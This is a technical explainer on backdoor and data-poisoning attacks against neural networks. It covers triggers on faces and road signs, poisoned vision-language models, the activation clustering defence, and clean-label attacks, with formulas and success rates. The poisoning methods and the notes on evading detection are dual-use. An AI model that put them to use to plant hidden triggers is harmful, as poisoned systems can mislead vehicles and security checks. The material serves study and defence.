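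Other triggers could work on any face. Some were glasses pasted over the eyes, and others were patterns blended into the whole image:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Here $x$ is the original face, $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training data, where a person might check the images, and a larger one later to trigger the backdoor. The same method works for glasses that look faint in the poisoned images but ordinary when someone wears them.

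| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Medium purple sunglasses | 57 | about 90% |
| Large black-framed glasses, faint in training | 57 | 7% |
| Random pattern, faint in training and stronger in use | 115 | 97% |

Clean accuracy stayed close to the 97.8% of an unpoisoned network in all of these cases. The black-framed glasses' low score shows how much the number of poisoned images needed depends on the trigger. The purple sunglasses are easier for the network to learn because they cover more of the face. With 577 poisoned images, every pair of faint glasses the researchers tried succeeded over 90% of the time.

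Poison rates for the whole training set understate the size of these attacks. Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the collection, but each person in it has only about 470 images on average, so the poison would make up roughly a tenth of the images labeled with the target's name. This share matters because the researchers trained the network on equal numbers of images per person in each pass through the data.

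The attack also worked, with some changes, when the developer started from a network that had learned faces from clean data and retrained only its final layer on the poisoned set. Five copies of one photograph were still enough, while the purple sunglasses needed 230 images to reach 93%. The Swedish experiment used the opposite order, training on poisoned data first and clean data later.

Real glasses were less reliable than pasted ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles, first in sunglasses and then in reading glasses. Digitally edited poison was not enough to make the real glasses work, so when testing each person they added 20 real photographs of the other four to the training data. With 20 edited images added as well, the sunglasses worked in every photograph of two of the friends. For the other three, some photographs still failed with 200 poisoned images.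 The reading glasses worked in at least one of each person's five photographs once the training data contained 80 poisoned images. That could be enough for an intruder who can try several poses at a door, but an attacker has much less control with a road sign.

### Distance and angle

As a car approaches a sign, the sign's image in the camera grows from a few pixels and its angle changes. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much a backdoor depends on conditions that match the poisoned data. They trained a detector on images with a 50-pixel trigger in the top left corner. The attack succeeded up to 87% of the time at that size, and clearly less often when they enlarged or shrank the trigger. In another test, they placed the trigger at 144 positions in the image, and the average success rate was only about 4%.

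Those experiments used general photographs, with the trigger at a fixed place in the image. A sticker on a sign moves with the sign, and *BadNets* had already placed and scaled its stickers to match. The low success rate across positions therefore doesn't apply directly to road signs, but it shows that a backdoor that works with the trigger in one position may not work in others. Liu and colleagues made their backdoor more reliable by using photographs of a mug from several angles as the trigger and varying their size and position.

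Other researchers have tried to make triggers work in varied conditions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes earlier attacks as too sensitive to physical factors and uses triggers that vary in size with the object. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) mentions training with simulated physical noise to tolerate changes in rotation and lighting. In *Dangerous Cloak*, Ma and colleagues (2022) filmed 19 videos (about 11,800 frames) to test a backdoor that hides an object from a detector. They report that it kept working as distance, angle and lighting changed. Their attacker either trains the detector for the victim or supplies a ready-made one for the victim to adapt, and is therefore stronger than an attacker who only contributes data.

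A trigger on a sign can also be hard for people to notice. *BadDet+* (2026) tests squares of different colours on images of traffic signs, including red and yellow squares that blend in with many signs, and finds that colour makes little difference to the attack. In *FIGhost* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues painted a heart on real signs in ink that is invisible until ultraviolet light turns it red. An attacker could paint the sign in advance and switch on the light when a particular car approaches.

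This trigger worked in at least 94% of 104 phone photographs taken from five metres away. Yuan and colleagues tested two detectors and two vision-language models, which can answer questions about an image in words. When asked what a vehicle should do at a sign with the trigger, the poisoned vision-language models could recommend an immediate stop. In a separate test on one of these models, the attack succeeded at least 79% of the time when slightly over 4% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. In their scenario, the attacker controls the whole training process and uploads the finished model for others to download.

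The success rate fell sharply beyond 20 metres. Yuan and colleagues argue that a car acts on a sign only once it is close, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds, and it may already have read the sign correctly from farther away. The main tests also took place in fairly dim light of 1,000 lux, which helps the ink stand out. A sunny afternoon can be 25 to 30 times brighter.

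### Repeated frames and maps

Whether an earlier correct reading protects the car depends on what the car's software does with that reading. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models from popular brands in the United States. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, however long that took.

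This makes it hard to hide a stop sign. Suppose a trigger fools the system in 90% of readings and the camera takes ten independent readings on the way to the sign. The trigger then has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of working every time. Real readings are not independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and failures tend to occur together. But if the trigger works only within 20 metres and the car reads the sign correctly at 30 metres, the system already has the correct reading in memory.

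An attacker who wants a false sign to appear, by contrast, may need only one wrong reading. The car's memory of earlier readings therefore makes it easier to turn another sign into a stop sign, as in *FIGhost*, than to remove a real stop sign. The *BadNets* attack removes a stop sign and adds a false speed limit at the same time. The car could still remember "stop" from an earlier reading alongside the false "speed limit", and the outcome would depend on how it handles the conflict.

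Wang and colleagues also tested stickers designed to hide signs from unpoisoned systems. These are evasion attacks, so the results are only indirect evidence about backdoors. The stickers failed in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, although the same methods had worked about half the time on average in the original research. In the other two combinations, the stickers hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs. So commercial systems can be vulnerable, but an attack's success on a research model doesn't reliably predict which ones. The cars traveled at five miles per hour or less in every run, so the tests don't show how they would behave in traffic.

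None of these experiments put a poisoned network into a production car. *BadNets* assumes that a carmaker outsources training to a dishonest provider, and *FIGhost* assumes that a developer downloads a poisoned model. Chen, Liu and colleagues show that an insider with access to the data might be enough to poison a model, but they studied face recognition rather than road signs. To endanger road users, a poisoned model would have to pass the carmaker's own tests, its trigger would have to work from the moment the sign becomes readable, and the car would have to act on the false reading. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this separately.

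A car could also compare what its camera detects with a map of known signs, and flag a missing stop sign or a new speed limit as suspicious. Wang and colleagues put up their test signs on the roof of a car park, where a map is unlikely to list any, and all four cars still displayed the unaltered signs. This weakly suggests that those cars did not need a map to confirm what the camera detected, at least before showing it to the driver. A car that brakes or accelerates by itself may apply a stricter check.

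## Activation clustering, a test for mislabelled backdoor examples

Checking a car's camera against a map limits the damage from a poisoned network already in use, but a developer who has the training data can look for the poison before the network goes into any car. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" looks wrong to anyone who sees it. Guo and colleagues describe checking labels as an obvious defence against mislabelled poison, but point out that it requires either people to inspect the data or a good automatic labeller. Activation clustering reduces the inspection needed. It uses the activations of a network trained on the data to split each class into two groups, then tests whether one of the groups is poison.

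Chen and colleagues published the method in 2018, and IBM added it to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, its open-source library of attacks and defences. IBM Research's release announcement, *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, gave the sticky note on a stop sign as an example of a backdoor attack.

### The attacker it assumes

The attacker can add training examples and choose their labels, but cannot influence the training process or alter the finished network. Chen and colleagues have in mind a malicious data curator, a malicious crowd worker or a compromised data source. The attacker chooses a source class, a target class $t$ and a trigger. If $f_T$ is the operation that puts the trigger on an input, the attacker takes inputs $x$ from the source class and adds the pairs

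$$(f_T(x),\ t)$$

to the training set. In the street-sign example, $x$ is a photograph of a stop sign, $f_T$ adds the sticker, and $t$ is "speed limit". A crowd worker fits this description only if the job includes supplying images. A worker who only adds labels would have to use a trigger that some of the images already contain.

The developer has the full training set, the trained network and its activations, but no examples known to be clean. Chen and colleagues present detecting poisoned data without trusted examples as their main advance. They describe earlier defences for handwritten digits that needed 10,000 to 60,000 trusted images, and a developer with that many has less need for untrusted ones. Rejecting examples that lower accuracy, as in the spam-filter experiments, does not help because a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on clean data.

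Activation clustering looks for examples whose true class differs from their label, so it does not cover clean-label poison. It also does not cover an attacker who controls training, which was the main scenario in *BadNets*, or a downloaded network that comes without its training data. It divides the data by class, so it does not apply directly to a language model that writes free text. The patent on the method, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021), also mentions poison that merely reduces a model's performance, but the 2018 experiments tested only backdoors.

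### From training data to two clusters

The procedure has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Run every training example through the trained network and record the activations of its last hidden layer, the layer just before the output.
3. Divide the examples by class.
4. Reduce the activations of each example to 10 numbers.
5. Split each class into two clusters using those numbers.
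6. Judge whether either cluster is poison.

In the first step, the developer deliberately trains a network that will be backdoored if the data contain enough poison. The developer uses this network to examine the data and does not release it.

Chen and colleagues cluster activations from only the last hidden layer because early layers respond to simple features such as edges, which reveal little about poison and may add noise. In their tests on digits, the last layer alone gave better results than a larger set of activations.

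The description of the third step is slightly inconsistent. The text divides examples by their labels, while the formal algorithm divides them by the network's predicted class. The two versions differ only on examples where the prediction doesn't match the label. If the network still assigns a poisoned example to its source class, the formal algorithm would group it with clean examples of that class.

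A hidden layer may have hundreds or thousands of units, and in so many dimensions it is harder to tell near points from far ones. The fourth step therefore reduces the activations to 10 components using independent component analysis, which finds combinations of activations that vary as independently as possible. Chen and colleagues found it more effective than principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most. Using six or 14 components instead of 10 made little difference.

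For the fifth step, they use an algorithm called k-means with $k = 2$. It starts with two provisional centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. If $z_i$ stands for the 10 numbers of example $i$ and the class has $m$ examples, the algorithm looks for the centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ that give the smallest total squared distance:

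$$\min_{\mu_1,\,\mu_2}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \min\big(\lVert z_i-\mu_1\rVert^2,\ \lVert z_i-\mu_2\rVert^2\big)$$

The researchers also tried three other clustering methods, including one that fits overlapping bell-shaped groups, but k-means gave the best combination of speed and accuracy.

This formula doesn't take poison into account, so the split separates poisoned from clean examples only if that reduces the total distance more than any other split. Suppose poison makes up a share $\beta$ of the class and lies at a distance $d$ from the clean examples, which spread out in a bell shape with standard deviation $\sigma$. Separating the poison reduces the total by about $\beta(1-\beta)d^2$ per example, while cutting the whole class through the middle reduces it by about $0.64\,\sigma^2$. For the first reduction to be larger, the poison has to lie about 2.7 standard deviations away if it makes up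 10% of the class, and about 8 if it makes up 1%. These figures are rough, because real activations are less regular and the fourth step can rescale them, but they show why small amounts of poison are harder to separate.

### Why the poison should form its own group

The network gives a poisoned stop sign and a real speed-limit sign the same output, but it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker in the first, and the features of a speed-limit sign in the second.

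In a hypothetical network, the last hidden layer has three units. The first responds to features of speed-limit signs, the second to features of stop signs, and the third to the sticker. The score for "speed limit" is 5 times the first activation plus 10 times the third. The score for "stop" is 5 times the second activation, and the network outputs the class with the higher score.

| Image | Activations | "Speed limit" score | "Stop" score |
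|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speed-limit sign | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Clean stop sign | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| Stop sign with sticker | (0, 1, 1) | 10 | 5 |

The network labels both the stop sign with the sticker and the clean speed-limit sign "speed limit", although their activations differ in all three units. The activations for the stop sign with the sticker are closer to those for the clean stop sign (a distance of 1) than to those for the clean speed-limit sign (about 1.7).

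Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons to expect this pattern in real networks. Poisoned examples mostly look like their source class, and a backdoored network must still distinguish clean examples of the source class from clean examples of the target class to pass ordinary tests. By contrast, training never requires the network to distinguish between kinds of example within one class, so those kinds should lie closer together.

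They checked this with a digit network that treated 7s, 8s and 9s as a single class, which they poisoned with 4s, 5s and 6s carrying the backdoor trigger. In a plot of the activations, the poisoned examples formed a group near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less clearly separated from one another.

The method therefore depends on latent separability, the assumption that poisoned and clean examples of the same class lie apart in the network's activations. Training does not guarantee this, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. In the imaginary network, the sticker could also switch off the stop-sign unit and switch on the speed-limit unit at an earlier layer. The poisoned image would then have the activations (1, 0, 0), and no clustering method could separate it from a real speed-limit sign.

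### Three ways to judge a cluster

K-means splits clean classes into two clusters as well, so Chen and colleagues propose three ways for the developer to tell whether one of the clusters is poison.

The most thorough is exclusionary reclassification. The developer removes a cluster from the training data, trains a new network on the rest and uses it to classify the removed examples. If they are clean, the new network should mostly give them their original label, because it has learned that class from the other cluster. If they are poisoned, it should mostly give them their source class, because it has no longer seen examples that link the trigger to the target class. The score is

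$$\text{ExRe} = \frac{l}{p}$$

where $l$ is the number of removed examples that the new network classifies as labelled, and $p$ is the number that it assigns to the most common other class. A score below a threshold, by default 1, means that the cluster is poisoned, and the most common other class is the suspected source. If the new network assigns 90 of 100 removed examples to "stop" and one to "speed limit", the score is 1/90, or about 0.01.

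This test works only if the removed cluster contains nearly all the poisoned examples. If enough of them remain in the training data, the new network will also learn the backdoor and assign the removed examples their false labels.

A cheaper test compares the sizes of the clusters. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples in the two clusters, the smaller one makes up the share

$$r = \frac{\min(n_1,\, n_2)}{n_1 + n_2}$$

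The developer estimates the largest share of the class that an attacker could have supplied and treats the smaller cluster as poison if $r$ is below that limit. The test assumes that k-means splits a clean class roughly in half but puts almost all the poison of a poisoned class into one cluster. Guo and colleagues describe limits of up to 30% and note that the method works only if poison is a minority of the class.

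The third judgement uses the silhouette score, a standard measure of how well a set of clusters fits the data. For each example $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the other cluster. Its silhouette is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\big(a(i),\, b(i)\big)}$$

and the score for the class is the average over all its examples. A score near 1 means two compact, well-separated clusters, and a score near 0 means that the division is more or less arbitrary. If the score is high, the developer treats the smaller cluster as poison, again on the assumption that the attacker supplied less than half of the class. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15 when there is no clean data for comparison.

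### Tests on digits, signs and film reviews

The researchers tested the clustering step on three datasets that they had poisoned themselves, so they knew which examples it should find. For the handwritten digits, they repeated the *BadNets* attack that labels each triggered digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. Every class was therefore both a source and a target.

With 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean digits with an average accuracy of 99.97%. When Chen and colleagues ran the same procedure on the images' pixels instead of the activations, accuracy was only 58.6%, well below the 90% that calling every image clean would score. Clustering pixels probably fails because the trigger covers a tiny part of the image, while handwriting varies a lot in slant and thickness. The network has learned to respond strongly to the trigger and to ignore much of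 that variation.

The size of the gap is less certain than these figures suggest, because some of them may come from a different experiment. The paper also reports the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of poisoned examples found, $FP$ is the number of clean examples wrongly flagged and $FN$ is the number of poisoned examples missed. For the digit 0, the accuracy was 99.89%, or 11 errors in 10,000 images. If 1,000 of those images were poisoned, 11 errors would give an F1 score of about 99.45%. The paper gives 99.83%, which fits about 3,300 poisoned images, so the results for activations may come from a test with 33% of the images poisoned. At that rate, clustering pixels reached an accuracy of 90.8% and an F1 score of 86.4%. Chen and colleagues say that activation clustering performed almost identically at 10%, 15% and 33%. It therefore still does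 much better than clustering pixels, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the poison rate.

The researchers cut the traffic signs out of video frames taken from a moving car and sorted them into five classes. They used the same kind of poison as *BadNets*, but the task was easier because the network did not have to find the signs in the photograph. Clustering separated poisoned from clean examples perfectly at poison rates of 15% and 33%.

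There is no result at a lower rate because, according to a footnote, the researchers could not plant a working backdoor in the sign network when poison made up 10% or less of the target class. An attacker may therefore need a lot of poison against this network, but the perfect score does not show how the defence would perform against a sign backdoor that works with less.

The third dataset consisted of Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, which a network sorted into positive and negative. The researchers took positive reviews, added the signature "-travelerthehorse" at the end and labelled them negative. The poisoned reviews equalled 10% of the clean negative reviews, or 9% of the class once added, and clustering again separated them perfectly. In one run, the clusters contained 4,798 clean reviews and 479 poisoned ones.

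Chen and colleagues also considered classes with several natural subgroups, where k-means might separate the subgroups instead of the poison. Poison from several source classes might itself split between clusters. They tested both possibilities with the merged class of 7s, 8s and 9s, which they used as a target and as a source, and with the warning signs, which include pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. The warning-sign class received poison from both stop signs and speed-limit signs. The clustering still worked, with accuracy of at least 99.9% in all five tests, although the subgroups were few and the poison was plentiful.

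### Telling a poisoned class from a clean one

The tests above measure how well the clusters separate poison in classes known to contain it. To find out whether a developer could recognise poisoned classes, the researchers compared networks trained on poisoned data with networks trained on clean data. Poison made up 15% of each digit class and of the speed-limit class, about 30% of the warning-sign class and about 9% of the negative reviews. Each cell in the table gives the value for the poisoned class, then the clean class.

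| Class | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | ExRe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 3 | 15% / 44% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 6.49 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digit 5 | 15% / 37% | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0 / 9.40 |
| Digits 7 to 9, merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
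| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

The size test works for most classes but cannot reliably separate the clean digit 4, which splits 30/70, from the poisoned warning signs, which split 29/71. A limit of 20% would miss the poisoned warning signs, and a limit of 35% would catch them but also flag the clean digit 4 and the clean merged class. A limit between 29% and 30% would work here, but a developer could not know that in advance. The overlap gets worse at the 33% poison rate from the earlier tests, because the poisoned cluster would then be larger than the smaller cluster of a clean 4.

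Flagging the smaller cluster in every class would discard many clean examples. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.detector.poison* documentation lists a rule of this kind, called "smaller", as an option. Applied to the ten clean classes in the table, it would discard between 30% and 47% of the examples in each. The patent by Chen and colleagues describes the rule for data that the developer already knows to be poisoned but mostly legitimate. It makes more sense there, though it would still discard clean data from any class that the attacker had not poisoned.

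The silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes also overlap. A threshold of 0.12 would give no false alarms in this table but would miss the poisoned digit 2 and the poisoned warning signs. Chen and colleagues write that the score was consistently higher for a poisoned class than for the same class without poison, and suggest using trusted data, where available, to set the threshold. A threshold set this way would not have helped with the warning signs, which score 0.09 with or without poison. All the scores are low by the usual standards for clustering, where 0.5 counts as a reasonable fit, so even the poisoned classes do not form two tight groups.

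Exclusionary reclassification was correct for every class, with scores of at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as the best automatic test.

The exact scores are less trustworthy, because several are inconsistent with the percentages printed beside them. In the clean digit 0 test, the new network classified 96% of the removed images as labelled. At most about 4% can have gone to any other class, so the score should be at least 21 even after allowing for rounding, but the paper gives 15.18. For the clean warning signs, the paper gives 100% and a score of 5.83, which would require about 17% to have gone to another class. At least nine of the 20 scores have similar mismatches. None of these changes a verdict at the default threshold of 1, since the percentages put every cluster on the correct side, but they make it hard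 to say how wide the margin is.

The percentages also suggest two weaknesses in the test. The new network gave only 57% of the removed images their original label for the clean digit 5, and only 62% for the clean merged class. If the removed cluster contains most examples of a rare but legitimate kind, a network trained on the remaining data may not recognise them, and a developer could mistake them for poison, although that did not happen here. For the poisoned speed-limit signs, the new network assigned only 45% of the removed images to their true source class, "stop", and almost none to "speed limit". The rest went to the other three classes. If most of those had gone to one class, the test would have detected the poison but misidentified its source.

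The method is also slow because each test requires a new training run. A ten-class digit network might need ten runs, and a face-recognition network with over a thousand people might need more than a thousand. The toolbox saves time by first applying a faster rule and retraining only to check the clusters that the rule marks as suspicious. This check removes false alarms, but it cannot find poison that the faster rule missed.

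### Checking clusters by eye and repairing the network

Chen and colleagues expect that a developer may want to look at a suspicious cluster before acting on it. For images, they propose a mosaic of thumbnails of all the images in the cluster, or an average of them. In the poisoned speed-limit class, the mosaic shows stop signs with a sticky note. The average works when the objects are similar and well aligned, as digits are. In the class labelled 0, one cluster's average looks like a 0, and the other's looks like a 9 with the trigger in the corner of the image.

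For text, they use a program that finds the main topics in a set of documents and lists typical words for each. The larger cluster of negative reviews produced words such as "bad" and "dull". The smaller one produced "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature, so the researchers could tell that its reviews were positive and what the trigger was.

Once the developer has found the poisoned examples, the simplest repair is to delete them and train a new network from scratch. A faster repair is to correct their labels and continue training the existing network on them. For example, an image of a 3 that contains the trigger and was labelled "4" is relabelled "3". The corrected examples still contain the trigger, so the network learns to ignore it.

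In the digit experiment, this took 14 epochs (passes through the training examples), compared with 80 for training from scratch. The actual saving is larger, because each of the 14 epochs covered only the relabelled images. Before the repair, a network trained on 33% poison misclassified between 31% and 35% of the images in each class when tested on a mixture of clean and triggered digits. This is about what one would expect if it got nearly all the triggered images wrong and the clean ones right. After the repair, it misclassified between 0% and 1.6%.

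Relabelling requires identifying the right source class. In the digit experiment this was easy, because all the poisoned images in a class came from one other digit. If a cluster contained triggered 4s, 5s and 6s, a single new label would be wrong for many of them. A developer could avoid this by using the new network's classification of each image, or by deleting the cluster and accepting the longer training time. The toolbox can also hold back some of the relabelled examples to test the repair, and its default target is a backdoor success rate of at most 1%.

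### What an attacker would have to change

An attacker who knows about the defence could try to make the poisoned examples produce the same activations as clean examples of the target class. Chen and colleagues thought this would be difficult under their assumptions. The attacker does not choose the network's design or training settings, so the poison would have to produce matching activations whatever the developer chose. The attacker could make fine adjustments to each poisoned image, as in an evasion attack, but the network might memorise those images and fail to respond to the trigger on new ones. To avoid that, the attacker would have to make similar adjustments to every input at the time of use, and could no longer just put a sticker on any stop sign.

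They concluded that there was no obvious way to evade the defence, but that more work was needed. IBM Research was more cautious when it announced the software, saying that attackers who know about a defence can efficiently bypass it and that dealing with them was a key next step. The 2018 experiments did not include such an attacker. Later researchers found ways to hide poison from the method, and the toolbox's documentation now refers users to work on the method's limitations.

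## Poisoned examples with correct labels

A person checking labels looks for mislabelled examples, as activation clustering does, and a simple program can pick out which examples to check first. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) put 100 images containing the backdoor trigger, most of them mislabelled, into a training set of 50,000. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank the whole set by how badly each label fitted its image. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. A reviewer who saw a few trucks labelled "bird", all with the same pattern in one corner, could discover the attack.

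Clean-label poison avoids this risk, but the attacker then needs another way to make the network learn the wrong thing.

### A dog with the features of a fish

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack meant to make a network misclassify one particular image. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label a certain photograph of a fish "dog". The attacker slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that it still looks like a dog but produces almost the same activations as the fish photograph. Anyone who labels the altered photograph will correctly call it a dog.

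The poisoned image $p$ is the image $x$ that minimises a sum of two distances:

$$p = \arg\min_{x}\ \lVert f(x) - f(t)\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert x - b\rVert_2^2$$

Here $t$ is the chosen image (the fish), $b$ is the original photograph of the dog, and $f$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, which activation clustering also uses. The first term is the squared distance between the activations of the poisoned image and those of the fish. The second is the squared distance between the pixels of the poisoned image and those of the dog. A large weight $\beta$ keeps the poisoned image looking natural, while a small one brings its activations closer to the fish's.

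Both distances can be small at once because many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in an activation. Imagine a unit that adds up 100,000 pixel values, half with a weight of 0.01 and half with a weight of −0.01. Raising every pixel in the first half by 2, on a scale from 0 to 255, and lowering every pixel in the second half by 2 changes the unit's output by 2,000. That is as much as turning about 780 pixels from black to white, but nobody would see it. (Some artists use tools that make similar changes to their pictures, to disrupt image generators.)

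When the developer trains the output layer, the boundary between the classes shifts to put the poisoned image on the dog side, even though its activations lie among those of fish. The chosen fish image has very similar activations, so it ends up on the dog side too. It is not in the training set, so the loss contains no term to keep it on the correct side.

Shafahi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network and its parameters but not the training data. They consider this reasonable because many developers download the same few public networks and retrain only the last layer. They tested this case with a public network and 900 photographs each of dogs and fish, adding one poisoned image per trial. Each of the 1,099 trials used a different chosen image, and all succeeded, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of only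 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%.

The task was unusually favourable to the attacker because the retrained layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the poisoned ones. The researchers warn that success rates of 100% are not generally possible.

The attack is much weaker when the developer retrains the whole network. In a demonstration with a frog as the base image and an airplane as the chosen image, a single poisoned frog image failed. The poison relies on a flaw in the early layers, which represent the poisoned frog image with the features of an airplane. Training on that image with its correct label repairs the flaw, and the image's activations move back among those of other frog images.

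To overcome this, the researchers made 50 poisoned images from different photographs and blended a faint copy of the chosen image into each at 30% opacity. The network could not easily separate the chosen image from all 50, so its activations moved with theirs. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time in getting birds labelled "dog" and 53% of the time in getting airplanes labelled "frog". It worked for 70% of the 50 airplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The network was small and only 74.5% accurate on clean images. The poisoned images were also less clean than before, and Shafahi and colleagues concede that some of the frogs blended with a faint airplane look altered.

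### From one chosen image to a reusable trigger

Feature collision does not require the attacker to alter the input when the model is in use. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where an intruder could not wear special glasses. But Guo and colleagues point out that the attack causes an error only on the chosen image. A clean-label backdoor works on images the attacker has never seen, if the attacker can add the trigger to them.

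A backdoor is harder to plant when the poisoned examples have correct labels. If the trigger is a sticker, a network can fit a stickered stop sign labelled "speed limit" only by responding to the sticker. When the sticker is on a correctly labelled speed-limit sign, the network can recognise the sign from its ordinary features and ignore the sticker.

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, got around this by altering a large share of one class. For handwritten digits, their trigger was a gradual brightening from left to right, by at most 30 levels out of 255, which is almost invisible against the dark background. They added it to some of the training images of one digit and left the labels unchanged. To test the attack, they added it to images of the other digits at the same or greater strength. Each cell in the table gives the attack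 success rate at the original strength, then at double strength.

| Share of target class altered | Target digit 2 | Target digit 4 | Target digit 7 | Target digit 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77% / 91% | 23% / 34% | 28% / 45% | 67% / 86% |
| 30% | 71% / 88% | 67% / 86% | 49% / 77% | 73% / 88% |
| 40% | 85% / 96% | 69% / 88% | 70% / 86% | 91% / 99% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97%. The network probably learns the brightening because its loss never reaches zero, even on images it classifies correctly. It can still lower that loss a little by using a feature that appears in 1,800 pictures of a 4 and in no pictures of other digits. Altering too many images would backfire, because the network would then need the trigger to recognise the class at all. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of a class, the network misclassified all the clean images of that class.

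Traffic signs were harder to attack. Barni and colleagues used 16 classes of German signs and added a pattern of faint stripes to 20% of the images in the target class. Depending on the target sign, the success rate was between 26% and 73% with the weakest trigger they tested, and between 78% and 93% with the strongest. These rates are averages over only the seven most easily attacked classes out of 15, so the average over all 15 must be lower.

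Barni and colleagues write that attacks with correct labels require about ten times as much poison as those with false labels, because an earlier attack with false labels had needed only 1–4%. The comparison may mix two kinds of poison rate. The 20–40% in the digit experiment is a share of one class, and amounts to only 2–4% of all the digits. Guo and colleagues give the rate for what appears to be the same earlier attack as 1.7–4.7% of the whole training set.

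### Images that are hard to classify

Turner and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 5,000 small training images in each of ten classes. With false labels, about 75 poisoned images were enough for a reliable backdoor. When they added the same trigger only to correctly labelled images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for just one of the ten classes, even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class.

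To solve this, they made the poisoned images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. When an image's content is harder to classify as a bird, the network has more reason to use the trigger. In the better of their two methods, they altered the pixels to increase the loss of a separate network, as in an evasion attack. The total change was equivalent to moving every colour value by about 5 levels out of 255, and the labels still looked right to the researchers on every image they inspected.

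With this change, 75 correctly labelled poisoned images (1.5% of the target class and 0.15% of the whole training set) were enough for a success rate above 50% in half the classes. Accuracy on clean images did not noticeably change.

To check the explanation, Turner and colleagues measured the network's loss on the poisoned images throughout training, with and without the trigger. The loss was as low as on clean images, or lower, when the trigger was present, but it stayed high without the trigger, so the network had never learned to recognise these images by their content.

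The other method used an image generator to blend each picture partly into another class, and it worked less well. Turner and colleagues suggest that the blended pictures are too blurry. A network can fit a blurry picture with only a weak link between the trigger and the target class, and that link can't override the clear features of an ordinary photograph. An experiment supports this, since a little random noise in the poisoned images strengthened the backdoor and a lot weakened it. *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence, separately tested the blending method by poisoning 25% of the target class. The attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on pictures of clothing, but failed on both at a weaker setting.

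Turner and colleagues' basic trigger was a black-and-white pattern in one corner, which a person checking the images could notice. With a fainter pattern, 75 images were no longer enough, but 300 were. The attacker could also use the faint pattern in training and the full one later. Wherever the faint pattern succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full one almost always succeeded.

### Tests under ordinary training conditions

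Each of these experiments used its own networks, training settings and limits on how far the images could change. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt four attacks in their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. Two were feature collision and Turner and colleagues' backdoor. The third, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019), surrounds the chosen image with several poisoned ones in the network's feature space and is meant to work on networks the attacker does not know. The fourth is a hidden-trigger backdoor, whose poisoned images have features similar to those of triggered images but do not show the trigger.

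The table gives success rates over 100 trials. An asterisk marks a condition that the original setting already included.

| Condition | Feature collision | Zhu's attack | Turner and colleagues' backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Common optimiser, with random crops and flips | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| A widely used network (ResNet-18) | 4% | 88%* | 80% | 18% |
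| Pixel changes of at most 8 levels out of 255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86%* | 2% |
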